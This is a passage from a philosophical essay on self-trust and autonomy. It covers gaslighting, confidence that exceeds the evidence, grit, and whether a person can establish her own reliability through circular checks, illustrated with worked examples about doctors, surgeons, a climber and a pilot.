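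Benson later argued that answerability is all there is to autonomy. Pisani (2024), in *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*, explains that, on this later view, a person makes her actions her own by claiming the authority to speak for them, which she can do only if she treats herself as worthy of that authority. Pisani objects that a person may never be challenged on some of her most important choices, so she may never have occasion to make them her own in this way. The view also implies that someone who gave in to a religious leader's pressure could make the act autonomous years later by defending it to critics. Benson accepts this implication, but it is hard to believe. Still, a sense of being answerable could be one of several conditions of autonomy, which is all the case of the doctor's wife supports.

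Even this weaker claim carries a practical risk. If people who lack self-respect are not autonomous, doctors and officials may feel free to make decisions for them, as the Victorian husband presumably did. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports that Uma Narayan counts a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion, partly because she wants to limit state interference. If a woman has lost her sense of being worthy to make her own decisions, those who follow Benson need another way to protect her right to make them.

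### Jones, El Kassar and the effects of social power

Jones describes self-trust as a stance with cognitive and emotional parts, which helps to explain how other people's treatment of someone affects that person's judgement. In *The politics of intellectual self-trust*, Jones argues that people create and sustain self-trust socially, which makes it "porous to social power". A man may come to trust himself more than his competence merits because everyone defers to him, and constant interruption may lead a woman to trust herself less.

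Jones (2021), in *From Group Scaffolded Individual Self-Trust to Group Self-Trust*, describes the emotional part of self-trust as an attitude of optimism, but thinks it is more than a feeling. It consists partly of a pattern in what a person sees as a reason to reconsider, defer or withhold judgement. People with too much self-trust seldom see such reasons, while people in a crisis of self-trust see them everywhere. Suppose two junior doctors present the same diagnosis and the consultant frowns. One assumes that the consultant is tired, while the other starts doubting her reading of the scan. Yet both might give the same estimate of how often their diagnoses are right. Showing the anxious doctor her good record may not help, since she can find reasons to doubt the record too.

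Nadja El Kassar thinks groups can protect people from this kind of damage. She is concerned with epistemic injustice, or wronging people as knowers, for example by giving their word less credit because of prejudice. Women with illnesses that doctors often fail to diagnose may regain confidence in their own observations when they meet others who take them seriously. El Kassar says a group has collective self-trust when its members believe they can trust the group's abilities and each other's, act and feel accordingly, and are mutually aware of this trust.

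Jones agrees that such groups matter but sees two problems. One, which El Kassar acknowledges, is that a group can make its members' self-trust worse. A misogynist who finds like-minded people online will become more confident in his opinions and better at dismissing evidence against them. Jones concludes that only well-calibrated self-trust, which roughly tracks competence, protects people against injustice. Being part of a group can improve calibration, because people who know that others will rely on their word tend to speak more carefully, so their competence rises along with their self-trust. But Jones admits that this may not help someone who started out with too much self-trust.

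The other problem is that El Kassar's definition describes individuals who trust one another, so it isn't clear that the *group* trusts itself. Jones thinks that a group can trust itself if it has a procedure for turning its members' opinions into a consistent view of its own and can examine that procedure. She describes a university committee on justice for First Nation staff and students that listens to its First Nation members, realises that it has given too little weight to lived experience, and changes its membership and how it reaches decisions. The committee has no feelings, but it can be more or less ready to see reasons to reconsider.

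Jones expects groups to be more reliable when they include diverse members with relevant expertise and don't let a few gurus control what the group believes. These criteria are sensible, but they won't always help people tell whether their own group is reliable. Jones says, for example, that a feminist group need not consider sexist views, because the diversity it needs is among people who share its commitments. A misogynist group could give the same reason for excluding feminists. To show that the misogynists are wrong, someone has to examine whether their beliefs are true, and mutual respect can't replace that examination.

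### Secure, defensive and damaged self-esteem

Tanesini traces misplaced self-trust to people's attitudes toward themselves. Psychologists measure self-esteem explicitly, by asking people whether they are competent or likeable, and implicitly, for example by asking how much they like the first letter of their name. People with secure self-esteem score high on both measures. People with defensive self-esteem rate themselves highly when asked but score low on the implicit measure. People with damaged self-esteem have a low opinion of themselves but score high on the implicit measure.

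Tanesini associates secure self-esteem with confident optimism, in which people rely on their abilities and treat their doubts as a reason to improve. She thinks arrogance comes from defensive self-esteem. Arrogant people feel under threat and protect themselves with an inflated view of their abilities, so they take criticism as an insult. Damaged self-esteem can lead to timidity, in which people accept their supposed failings as unchangeable and fear that others will notice them. It can also lead to servility, in which people seek the approval of those with more power and adopt their opinions.

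These attitudes lead people to choose or interpret evidence about themselves in ways that further distort their self-opinion. People with defensive self-esteem prefer to compare themselves with people who do badly, and they often avoid preparing for difficult tasks. A defensive trainee surgeon, for example, might not practise before an assessment. He can then blame a failure on the lack of practice or credit a pass to his talent, so either result leaves his opinion of himself intact. People with damaged self-esteem compare themselves with those they think are better, and they attribute their successes to luck.

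This explains how someone can have plenty of experience and still misjudge her ability, but the measurements behind the explanation are less reliable. Tanesini notes that different implicit measures of self-esteem correlate poorly, so they may not measure the same thing. She also mentions evidence that people with damaged self-esteem respond well to encouragement, which doesn't fit the resignation she attributes to timid people. Her evidence about secure self-esteem mostly concerns motivation. People who have it try harder after criticism and persist longer at difficult tasks. That should help them become competent, but it doesn't show directly that they know how competent they are.

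Tanesini's account also suggests that secure self-trust is partly a matter of luck. She thinks people can develop it only if they generally feel that what matters to them is not in constant danger. Lee had good reason to feel threatened by the extra people in the operating room, and working on self-esteem would not have made them leave.

### Gaslighting and honest criticism

Benson's doctor believed his own diagnosis, so it may seem too harsh to call what he did gaslighting. Kirk-Giannini, in *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*, argues that gaslighting doesn't require an intention to manipulate anyone. What matters is the dilemma that the speaker creates. His listener must either believe him and doubt her own competence, or conclude that he is unreliable or even malicious and live with the consequences. On the original version of this theory, a man gaslights a woman, roughly, when:

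1. He intentionally tells her something.
2. She knows, and he could know, that if it is true, she has good reason to think she lacks some basic competence.
3. He doesn't know that it is true, or that she lacks this competence.
4. She gives his word significant weight.

The doctor meets all these conditions. Kirk-Giannini included the word "basic" to avoid counting ordinary disagreements as gaslighting, but Hill (2024) gives a counterexample in *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement*. Paula tells her fellow philosophers that they ignore her because she is a woman, and supports this with complicated statistics. They know she is right, but they tell her that women can't do advanced statistics, and she begins to doubt herself. This looks like gaslighting, although her peers grant that she has all the basic abilities.

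Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, accepts the example and drops the word "basic". Ordinary disagreements still don't count, because one mistake in a difficult subject is weak evidence of incompetence. Even an excellent palaeontologist can be wrong about what killed the dinosaurs. But if someone looks at a large yellow vase in good light and thinks it is blue, something is probably wrong with her eyes or mind. A man who tries to convince her that she has made this mistake is therefore challenging her competence, even if he mentions only the vase. Paula's peers challenge hers by saying outright that she lacks it. If they had said only that she must have made an error somewhere, Kirk-Giannini thinks "bullshitting" would be a more accurate word for what they did.

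This is useful advice for anyone facing criticism, since it separates "you got this wrong" from "you can't do this". It also explains why the nurse who tells the medical resident that he has been awake for 36 hours isn't gaslighting him. She knows that what she says is true. But the resident and the doctor's wife each hear from a credible person that they are in no state to judge, and neither can tell whether that person is honest. If the resident should become less confident, it seems that the wife should too. The instrument view would then imply that she should lose confidence in herself, which, according to Benson, takes away some of her freedom.

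One difference is that the resident can easily check what the nurse says, by counting the hours or by asking a rested colleague to read the chart. *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (2023) describes gaslighters as undermining a person's conception of herself as an independent source of judgement, and someone who has lost that conception may not think she is fit to check anything. Hinchman and Westlund (2023), in *Trust, Mistrust, and Autonomy*, discuss a similar problem in how online recruiters for the Islamic State indoctrinated young people. The recruits were willing to listen to criticism of their beliefs, which is normally a good thing, but the recruiters exploited this to turn them against family and friends and to weaken their ability to recognise warning signs. Hinchman and Westlund think that a trustworthy adviser instead helps people notice important evidence against trusting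 her. The nurse, for example, should not object if the resident asks someone else.

Outsiders can sometimes help when the victim can't check for herself. Bagnoli (2023) argues in *Normative Isolation* that gaslighters isolate their victims from the wider community, and that bystanders can either contribute to this isolation or help victims regain their standing. But if the doctor's wife asked for a second opinion, every physician in London might give her the same diagnosis.

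### Authority to decide and competence to decide well

If every physician agrees that the wife's mind is defective, she may be justified in believing it, even though it is false. Her self-respect doesn't give her evidence against them. People owe themselves and each other respect simply as persons, regardless of competence. The worst surgeon in the hospital deserves as much of this respect as the best, so if it justified the best surgeon in believing that she operates well, it would also justify the worst in believing that he does.

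Self-respect does support a different claim, that some decisions are a person's own to make. This authority over one's own life is a right, and it depends very little on being good at deciding. A patient may refuse an operation even if her surgeon understands the risks far better than she does. His competence gives him reason to advise her and gives her reason to listen, but it doesn't transfer the decision to him. Authority over other people's lives often does depend heavily on skill. The surgeon's self-respect gives him no right to operate on anyone. He needs the patient's consent, and the hospital should let him operate only if he is competent.

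*Self‐Trust, Social Roles, and Autonomy* distinguishes the self-trust people have in a particular role from more general forms, and argues that too much or too little self-trust can undermine autonomy. Looking at someone's role makes it easier to tell which kind of claim they are making. As a nurse, Lee had to meet professional standards, and she could trust herself only as far as she had reason to think she met them. She needed no special skill to be entitled, as a patient, to object to the people in the room.

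The two claims partly overlap. Benson's sense of worthiness includes a person's belief that she is competent to answer for her conduct, and that belief can be wrong. Someone with advanced dementia, for example, may be unable to explain or even remember what she did. Govier's conditions also include a positive sense of one's competence, so both philosophers need evidence. But answering for one's conduct takes much less ability than performing surgery, and nearly every adult can do it. The doctor's wife could probably have explained clearly why she stayed at home.

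On some subjects, the person with the authority is usually also the best judge. Nobody knew better than Lee what she could bear. Doctors who dismiss what a patient says about her own pain fail to respect her and ignore some of their best evidence.

Respect may also lead people to look more carefully at evidence about skill. Paula should give little weight to her peers' opinion of her skill at statistics, because they would say the same about any woman. But this is because prejudiced testimony is unreliable, and the same reasoning applies to undeserved praise. The novice surgeon whose supervisor compliments everyone should discount the compliments, however much they help her self-esteem.

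The doctor's wife can therefore take her husband's diagnosis seriously without giving up her right to decide. She might ask someone to check the household accounts, in case she has muddled them, and still choose for herself whether to go out to dinner. Few people could doubt their own judgement and still hold on to that right while everyone around them treated such doubts as a reason to ignore their wishes. Her husband could make this much easier by asking her whether she wants to go and acting on her answer, even if he is convinced that her mind is defective.

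## The view that confidence may exceed the evidence when it helps

A person who trusts herself may perform better because she does, even though self-respect is no evidence of skill. Some philosophers think this benefit can make it reasonable for her to be more confident than the evidence of her skill supports. William James gave the classic example in his nineteenth-century essay *The Sentiment of Rationality*. A climber in the Alps is stuck in a place he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never tried anything like it, so he has no evidence that he can do it. If he feels confident, his feet will be steady and he will land safely. But if he decides it would be wrong to believe something without evidence, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair, and fall.

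Lee (1999), in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, presents the climber as a case of a belief that helps to make itself true. To see what the example justifies, suppose that the climber's chance of landing safely depends on his confidence, c, as follows:

chance of success = 0.4 + 0.5c

If his confidence is 0.5, his chance is 0.65, so he is less confident than he should be. If he is certain, his chance is 0.9, so he is too confident. Only a confidence of 0.8 matches the chance it produces, since 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If he started at 0.5 and kept correcting his confidence to match his chance, he would move to 0.65, then 0.725, then about 0.76, getting steadily closer to 0.8.

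The climber's evidence therefore supports a confidence of 0.8 once it includes the effect of his own state of mind, so this confidence is not wishful thinking. Morton and Paul (2019) make a similar point in *Grit* about self-fulfilling beliefs in general. If such beliefs are justified, it is because they will be true if the person holds them, not because they will be good for him.

The climber would still be safest if he were certain, because his chance would then be 0.9. So the most useful level of confidence is higher than the accurate one. But this extra confidence can harm him if he has an alternative. If a rescue party has a 0.95 chance of reaching him in time, and he is certain he can make the leap, he will jump and lower his chance of survival to 0.9.

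In James's version, confidence makes more difference than this. The climber will be right whether he believes he will succeed or doubts it. Suppose his chance of success is 0.9 if his confidence is above one half, and 0.1 otherwise. Then confidence of 0.9 and confidence of 0.1 are both accurate, and nothing he could learn about the leap would favor one over the other. It seems reasonable for him to choose 0.9 because he wants to live. But James did not think people may believe whatever they like about things they can't affect, such as the movements of the stars. Similarly, the confidence of the pilot flying to Hawaii has no effect on how much fuel is in her tank.

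### How much confidence helps

In the 1970s the psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term **self-efficacy** for a person's belief that she can do what a particular task requires. He argued that people with more of it try harder and persist longer after setbacks. *Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance* (Stajkovic and Luthans, 1998) combined 114 studies with 21,616 participants and found a substantial correlation, 0.38, between self-efficacy and performance at work. But people who are good at something often know it, so their skill could explain both their confidence and their results.

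Talsma, Schüz and colleagues (2018) tried to separate cause from effect in *I Believe, Therefore I Achieve (and Vice Versa)*, which combined 11 studies that followed 2,688 people over time. Earlier academic performance predicted later self-efficacy with a standardised effect of about 0.21, while earlier self-efficacy predicted later performance with an effect of about 0.07. Confidence may therefore help students a little, but most of the connection seems to come from performance affecting confidence.

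Confidence can also hurt performance. In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) raised the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 students playing a logic game, and those students did worse in the next round. In a second study of 104 students, self-efficacy led to overconfidence and more mistakes in logic. A student who feels sure of passing an exam may likewise revise less. If her chance of passing is 0.9 − 0.5c, where c is her confidence, then her confidence is accurate only at 0.6, and any extra confidence makes her more likely to fail.

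The effect of confidence probably depends on how it changes what people do. Morton and Paul describe an experiment by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker with spatial reasoning tests, on which men usually score higher than women. The difference effectively disappeared when participants had to answer every question, which suggests that less confident people had been giving up on questions they could have answered. Confidence helps with a task like that, where the main danger is giving up too soon, but it is likely to hurt if carelessness is the bigger risk.

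Psychologists also dispute whether people are better off with an inflated view of themselves. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that most mentally healthy people overrate themselves, their control over events and their prospects, and that these "positive illusions" help them be happy and productive. Colvin and Block (1994), in *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental Health?*, replied that the evidence did not establish this. Someone who says she is kinder than average may be right, and researchers can't tell whether her belief is an illusion without an independent measure of her kindness.

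*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2019) gave Taylor and Brown some support. This review combined 299 samples, totalling 126,916 participants, and found that people with inflated views of themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed. They also made a good impression on strangers, but this advantage disappeared among people who had known them for a long time. *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?* (Humberg, Dufner and colleagues, 2019) used tests of reasoning and vocabulary to separate a high opinion of one's ability from an exaggerated one. Across five studies with 2,823 participants, most measures of adjustment depended mainly on how highly people rated themselves, not on whether they overrated themselves.

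According to these findings, an able person can get most of the benefit without any illusion, though a less able person might need one to feel as good. But a surgeon's happiness with her life is weak evidence of how well she performs bypasses.

### Demanding more evidence before giving up

Unlike the climber's leap, most difficult goals take years, and believing in success is rarely enough to bring it about. Morton and Paul therefore defend a different kind of confidence. They focus on grit, the capacity to persevere with a difficult long-term goal. They think that people often quit because setbacks convince them they will fail, and that gritty people are slower to draw this conclusion.

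Suppose a student has turned down a good job to start a PhD. She values finishing it at 10 and a career in law at 6, and thinks her chances of success are 0.7 and 0.9. The PhD has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7 and law has 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so she should stay. Then she gets a poor grade and misses some deadlines, and her confidence falls to 0.5. The expected value of the PhD is now only 5, so she should leave. If everyone recalculated like this after each setback, few people would finish anything difficult, since most long projects go through periods when they look likely to fail.

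Morton and Paul don't want the student to ignore her grades. If she did, she wouldn't know what to improve or when to stop. Instead, they distinguish the evidence a person reasons from and the standard that determines how much evidence she needs before she changes her mind. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The evidence about a distant goal is often inconclusive, so rational people can differ about how much of it they need before they conclude that they will fail.
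2. Concern for truth rules out some standards, such as one that would let a person ignore overwhelming evidence of failure.
3. If several standards remain, a person may use the one that best serves her aims.
4. Someone pursuing a difficult goal needs protection from giving up too soon, so she has reason to use a demanding standard.

An impartial observer doesn't need this protection, so he may conclude from the student's first bad year that she will probably fail, while she reasonably waits for more evidence. She still keeps track of the bad news and uses it to change how she works. If it continues, her confidence should at some point fall sharply.

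The higher standard applies only to evidence that arrives after a person commits to a goal. Morton and Paul imagine an adult who has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes, has never managed it, and resolves to become a world-class middle-distance runner. His resolution doesn't weaken the evidence he already had, which was strong enough, even by a demanding standard, to show that he would fail.

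Morton and Paul also think that the right standard depends on a person's circumstances. A student from a poor family who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to remain sensitive to early signs of failure. Studies that link grit to success have mostly looked at people who were in a position to take risks, such as cadets at West Point and students at Ivy League universities. They note that a 2017 review by Credé and colleagues gives reasons to doubt the size of grit's effect even in these groups.

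Those who think that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence will reject the argument's first premise. Even if they are wrong, good data leave the student fewer reasonable degrees of confidence to choose from. If her department's records show that three in ten students with her grades finish, it is hard to see how her commitment could entitle her to a confidence of 0.7. She would need some reason to think she differs from those students, most of whom were also committed.

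*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the problem of how a person's deliberation before she commits herself fits with her deliberation afterwards. On Morton and Paul's account, a student who hasn't chosen a subject could reasonably conclude from one disastrous grade that she isn't good enough at physics. If she got the same grade a week after choosing physics, she could reasonably remain unconvinced. If she notices this, she may wonder whether she still believes in her ability only because she wants to carry on. She can reply that neither standard of evidence was uniquely correct, but that may not reassure someone who wants to know how good she is at physics.

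### Deciding and predicting

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić, 2012) starts from a related problem. Suppose Ben resolves to give up smoking, knowing that only three in ten people like him succeed. Believing that he will succeed seems to go against the evidence, but if he believes that he probably won't, his resolution doesn't seem serious. In the 3:AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, Marušić rejects the suggestion that people in Ben's position should promise only to try.

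His solution, in *Evidence and Agency*, is that Ben sees his future differently from everyone else because he can decide what to do instead of predicting it. If Ben applied for a treatment that a clinic gave by lottery to three in ten applicants, he could only predict whether he would get it. But whether he smokes is up to him. His decision is made rational by reasons such as his health and his children, not by statistics about other smokers. If quitting is important to him, he can rationally believe that he will do it, even though the evidence suggests otherwise. Treating his own future conduct as something he can only predict would be what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

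This view is partly right, because a man who answers "Will you be faithful?" with a percentage has misunderstood the question. But people who know their weaknesses often make good use of predictions. For example, a gambler who expects to give in can ask the casino to ban him. Marušić accepts that such precautions require a person to look at himself as an observer would, and thinks this is sometimes the right thing to do. Marušić also wants people to take account of how *difficult* an action will be, but it isn't clear that the gambler can do this properly without considering how often he has failed.

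Marušić's argument is also limited in scope, since it may justify trust in one's own will but not in one's competence. Marušić says that an action is up to us if we won't fail at it as long as we keep trying. Morton and Paul object that people with difficult goals seldom know whether this is true of them. The PhD student can decide to keep working, but not that her work will be good enough. Similarly, the newly trained surgeon can decide to study the scans, to concentrate, and to call for help if the bleeding won't stop. She can't decide to have the skill that Thursday's operation requires, and has to find out whether she does.

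### Self-trust as a value

Robert Pasnau thinks self-trust can be worth having even when it doesn't help a person succeed. He describes Mike and Elinor, who disagree about whether the government should tax the rich to help the poor. Each considers the other equally intelligent and well informed. Pasnau assumes for the sake of argument that both should suspend judgement if they cared only about truth. He argues that they may still keep their opinions, because self-trust has a value of its own that bears on what people ought to believe. They aren't required to keep them, so Elinor would do nothing wrong by suspending judgement.

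Pasnau supports this by describing what Elinor would lose. She understands Mike's arguments, but they don't persuade her. If she gave his view equal weight, she would have to base her opinion on his intelligence rather than on any merit she could see in his position, and her beliefs would no longer reflect how the question looks to her. Pasnau considers this a kind of alienation.

Pasnau's theory has to explain why self-trust is sometimes just stubborn. In another of his examples, David and Kathrin are skiing in the backcountry and find hard layers of snow between soft ones. David remembers from their avalanche class that this means danger, while Kathrin remembers that it means the snow is stable. Pasnau says that neither should insist. The difference from Mike's case is that Kathrin has invested nothing of herself in the question, whereas Mike has thought about politics for years and his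 views are part of who he is. Pasnau doesn't think the danger explains why the skiers shouldn't insist, because it would be equally silly to insist on one's memory of a cupcake recipe.

This describes well what people admire, but it is a poor rule for belief. People find it hardest to judge evidence fairly on questions central to their identity, so Pasnau gives them the most freedom where they are most likely to misuse it. Elinor could also avoid alienation another way, by continuing to argue for her view and saying truthfully that she finds it more convincing, while admitting that she may well be wrong. Pasnau replies that we admire thinkers less when we learn that they don't believe what they defend. That may be true, but we might also admire a thinker who defends an idea tenaciously and is honest about how likely it is to be right. Fabienne Peter (2019), in *Epistemic Self-Trust and Doxastic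 Disagreements*, argues against the view that self-trust gives a person a reason to hold firm.

Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, focuses on what happens to people who keep giving up their opinions. Barker observes that everyday events often make people wonder whether they can rely on their judgement. For example, a colleague laughs and tells a teacher that he is too gullible. The teacher can't stop to investigate how reliably he detects lies, so if self-trust required a belief, based on good evidence, that he was reliable, he would have to abandon a great many opinions. Barker concludes that self-trust must sometimes consist of optimism instead of belief. An optimistic person relies on her ways of forming beliefs and presumes that they will serve her well, without having established this.

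In Barker's main example, Kazimira is an excellent journalist whose colleagues constantly disagree with her at editorial meetings. Many rules for responding to disagreement would require her to revise her opinion each time, and so to stop relying on her skill as a journalist to answer the disputed question. Each rule applies only to that question, but if Kazimira follows it week after week, she may start to doubt herself in general. She may give way to people who know less than she does and lose confidence in opinions unrelated to her work.

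Barker offers no data on how often this happens, though it is easy to believe. It doesn't follow that the rules are false. If Kazimira ends up less confident than her record warrants, she has lowered her confidence further than the rules require, and under the same rules she should raise it again. The example does give her a practical reason to write down which of her disputed stories turn out to be true, and it gives her editor a reason to run the meetings differently. Optimism can't replace such a record, because the healer who relies on her dreams is optimistic about them too.

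### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

Evidentialists hold that only evidence can be a reason for belief. They can accept that confidence is often useful, but they say its usefulness is a reason to do something, not a reason to think anything is true. If someone offered you £1,000 to believe that the number of stars is even, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief, but you would know no more about the stars. You probably couldn't form the belief directly either. The discussion of McCormick's book *Believing Against the Evidence* notes that everyone agrees people can cause themselves to believe things indirectly. You might, for example, pay a hypnotist.

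This distinction explains what is right about wanting the climber to be certain. Suppose nobody is coming to rescue him, and he has a pill that will raise his confidence from 0.8 to 1. He should take it, since it raises his chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.9. His confidence will then be 0.1 higher than his evidence supports, so it will be unreasonable even though his decision to take the pill was reasonable.

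Evidentialists can also recommend that the student work as hard as she would if she expected to succeed, without believing that she will. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) proposes hope as an explanation of perseverance, and a person can hope for something she thinks unlikely. Morton and Paul doubt that this is enough. They compare a person who thinks she will probably fail, but acts as though she will succeed, to someone who believes a ladder is unsound and climbs it anyway. If she has good alternatives, she needs some reason to spend years on this goal instead.

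That objection is fair, but it counts against the student's plan as much as against hope. If the evidence indicates she will probably fail, and she would be nearly as happy in law, perhaps she should leave. If she cares enough about the PhD to accept a 30% chance, she can stay without believing her chance is any better, and hope may then help her keep working. The climber's case is different because his belief affects his footing, and he may not be able to fake that belief.

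### When other people bear the risk

James's climber risks only his own life. The surgeon may also perform better when she is confident, but her patient bears most of the risk. Suppose her chance of completing a bypass safely is 0.81 + 0.1c, where c is her confidence that she will succeed. Confidence of 0.9 is accurate, because it gives a chance of 0.9, and certainty would raise that chance to 0.91. But suppose the chance would be 0.95 with a senior colleague beside her. If she is certain that she will succeed alone, she will see no need to ask for help, and her patient's chance will be 0.91 instead of 0.95.

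Her confidence can also mislead people who have to make decisions of their own. Marušić raises the worry that someone who promises to do something he may well fail to do risks misleading the person he promises. Similarly, if the surgeon tells the patient that nothing can go wrong, the patient can't weigh the risk before he consents. She can still use whatever steadies her hands once the operation has begun. Before then, when she advises the patient and decides whether to call her colleague, she should use the figure her results support.

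## Whether an agent can vouch for its own reliability

A surgeon who wants to estimate her reliability from her results first needs to know what those results were. A death on the operating table is obvious, but many professional judgements have no clear outcome, so somebody has to decide which were right. If the surgeon decides this herself, using the judgement she is trying to test, she may learn nothing about how reliable it is.

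Suppose a doctor looks at twenty X-rays and says of each whether the bone is broken. She has no idea how good she is at this, so she treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, and it gives her an expected reliability of 1/2. A colleague then orders CT scans, which confirm 18 of her 20 answers. If her reliability is r, the chance of getting 18 right and 2 wrong is proportional to r¹⁸(1 − r)², which is much larger for high values of r than for low ones. When she weights each value of r accordingly, the average is:

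expected reliability = (18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19/22, or about 86%

This is a little below 18/20, because twenty answers are too few to outweigh her starting point completely.

Now suppose there are no scans, and she marks her answers by looking at the same X-rays again. If she sees what she saw the first time, she will give herself 20 out of 20, however reliable she is. This score was certain whatever the value of r, so it makes no value more probable, and her expected reliability is still 1/2.

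Suppose, more realistically, that her second look agrees with her first on 18 of the 20. This doesn't help her establish her reliability either. Even if her errors on the two occasions are independent, she agrees with herself whenever she is right twice or wrong twice. If she is right with probability r, the probability of this is r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.905 whether she is right 95% of the time or 5% of the time. Her agreement makes it more probable that she is either very good or very bad, but her expected reliability stays at exactly 1/2.

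### Circular support

A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can ask for a scan, but people who want to test their senses have no independent check, as Alston argued in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the window could take a photograph, but somebody would have to look at it, which again relies on sight. People who rely on their senses make successful predictions, but they know this only because they have seen the predictions come true.

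Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises that come from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are plausibly all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. An argument that uses premises from a source to support that source's reliability is **epistemically circular**. Unlike in an ordinary circular argument, the premises don't include the conclusion, but anyone who had to defend them for long enough would end up appealing to it.

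Alston thought that the track record of our senses could justify us in believing they are reliable, even though we have to use our senses to check that record. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable source, whether or not the believer knows that the source is reliable. So if our senses are reliable, we are justified in believing each premise, and we can reason from them to the conclusion. But Alston saw that a crystal-ball gazer can say the same, since if crystal balls are reliable, their record will show it. The argument therefore doesn't help anyone who wants to know which sources to trust. Thomas Reid had compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable to asking a man whether he is honest.

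The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers whether the only fault of these arguments is that they can't persuade a sceptic, who will doubt the premises as much as the conclusion. An example from Jonathan Vogel suggests that they have another. Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and doesn't know this. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge was right. She does this on many other days and concludes from her flawless log that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning fails even though she has no sceptic to persuade. Vogel calls her procedure **bootstrapping** and presents it as an objection to reliabilism, because each of her steps seems reliable.

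Reliabilists can reply that bootstrapping as a whole is unreliable, because people can apply it to bad gauges as well as good ones and so often reach false conclusions. Briesen discusses this reply in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, along with Vogel's objection that it is hard to say which type of process Roxanne is using. Deciding which group of pilots our pilot belongs to raises a similar difficulty.

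Stewart Cohen argues that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism. If a theory lets a source give someone knowledge before she knows the source is reliable, she can use that knowledge to show that it is reliable, which seems too easy. Cohen considers requiring her to know that the source is reliable, but this requirement is too weak because it doesn't say whether she must know this before the source can give her knowledge. Sosa, for example, distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of how reliable one's sources are. Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Roxanne could acquire both kinds by keeping her log.

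If she must know that the gauge is reliable *before* she learns anything from it, and the same rule applies to every source, she will need a second source to establish that the first is reliable, and a third to establish that the second is. Her sources are limited, so she must eventually return to one she has already used. Ancient sceptics called this the problem of the criterion. Foley answers that people may start by trusting their faculties without proof.

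The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there seems to be no completely satisfactory solution. Still, the example of the doctor's X-rays suggests a fairly simple explanation of Roxanne's mistake. If her gauge had been stuck on "full", her log would have been just as flawless. She may be entitled to rely on the gauge without checking it, as people rely on their memories, but the log adds nothing to that entitlement. If a mechanic told her that gauges of this kind are often faulty, the log would not help, because she would have reason to doubt every entry.

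### What makes a check independent enough

Jonathan Weisberg thinks we should reject all reasoning like Roxanne's. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that a blanket ban is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the bad cases. The doctor's example suggests one such restriction. Passing a check is evidence of someone's competence only to the extent that she would be more likely to pass if she were competent than if she were not.

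The person who checks a radiologist's answers doesn't have to be better than she is. Suppose a colleague reads 80% of X-rays correctly, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers. If she is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the X-rays. If she is right 60% of the time, they will agree on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Over a few hundred X-rays, she could easily tell these two rates apart, provided she has another way to know how accurate her colleague is.

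When a doctor checks her X-ray readings against a colleague's, it matters more that their mistakes are unrelated than that the colleague is skilled. Children's bones have growth plates, which an inexperienced doctor can mistake for fractures. If the same teacher taught both doctors to make this mistake, they will agree about every growth plate and be wrong each time. A mediocre colleague who trained elsewhere may therefore help her find the mistake when a brilliant one who also makes it can't.

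A check only has to be independent of the ability it tests. The doctor may use her eyes to read the CT report, since nobody doubts that she can read. If she were worried about her eyesight, she would need someone else to read the report to her.

She should also consider which of her answers get checked. If doctors order a scan only when she reports a fracture, they will discover her false alarms but not the fractures she misses. She could then have a nearly perfect record and still send people home with broken wrists. Asking for scans of a random sample of patients would fix this.

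Looking again can still help her. If her two readings disagree, at least one was wrong, so she may catch a mistake. If she already has reason to think she is better than chance, agreeing with herself can also give her some confidence. Suppose she knows that she is right either 60% or 95% of the time and that her errors are unrelated. She will agree with herself on 52% of the X-rays in the first case and 90.5% in the second. Zagzebski is therefore right that a circular test can be better than none as long as it is possible to fail it, which was not true of Roxanne's log.

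### The pilot's perfect record

Level-splitting, the view that the pilot may trust her calculation while believing that she has probably miscalculated, seems to permit bootstrapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on higher-order evidence credits this objection to Horowitz. Suppose the pilot does twenty fuel calculations at an altitude where pilots are right half the time. She happens to get them all right, so on this view she may be 0.99 confident in each answer. She also remembers each answer. If she concluded that she had enough fuel, and she does, then she was right.

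If the pilot is 99% confident in each of twenty calculations, she will expect to have got 19.8 right. A pilot whose answers were no better than coin tosses would have only one chance in 1,048,576 of getting all twenty right. By this reasoning, the pilot could dismiss the possibility that the altitude has affected her without landing or even putting on an oximeter. This is absurd, and she would find the same argument equally convincing if she had got half the calculations wrong.

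Defenders of level-splitting could say that her opinion of herself should depend only on evidence about herself, such as the altimeter reading. But her conclusion follows trivially from two beliefs they allow her to have. They would have to forbid her to combine them, and it is hard to see why they should if neither belief is faulty.

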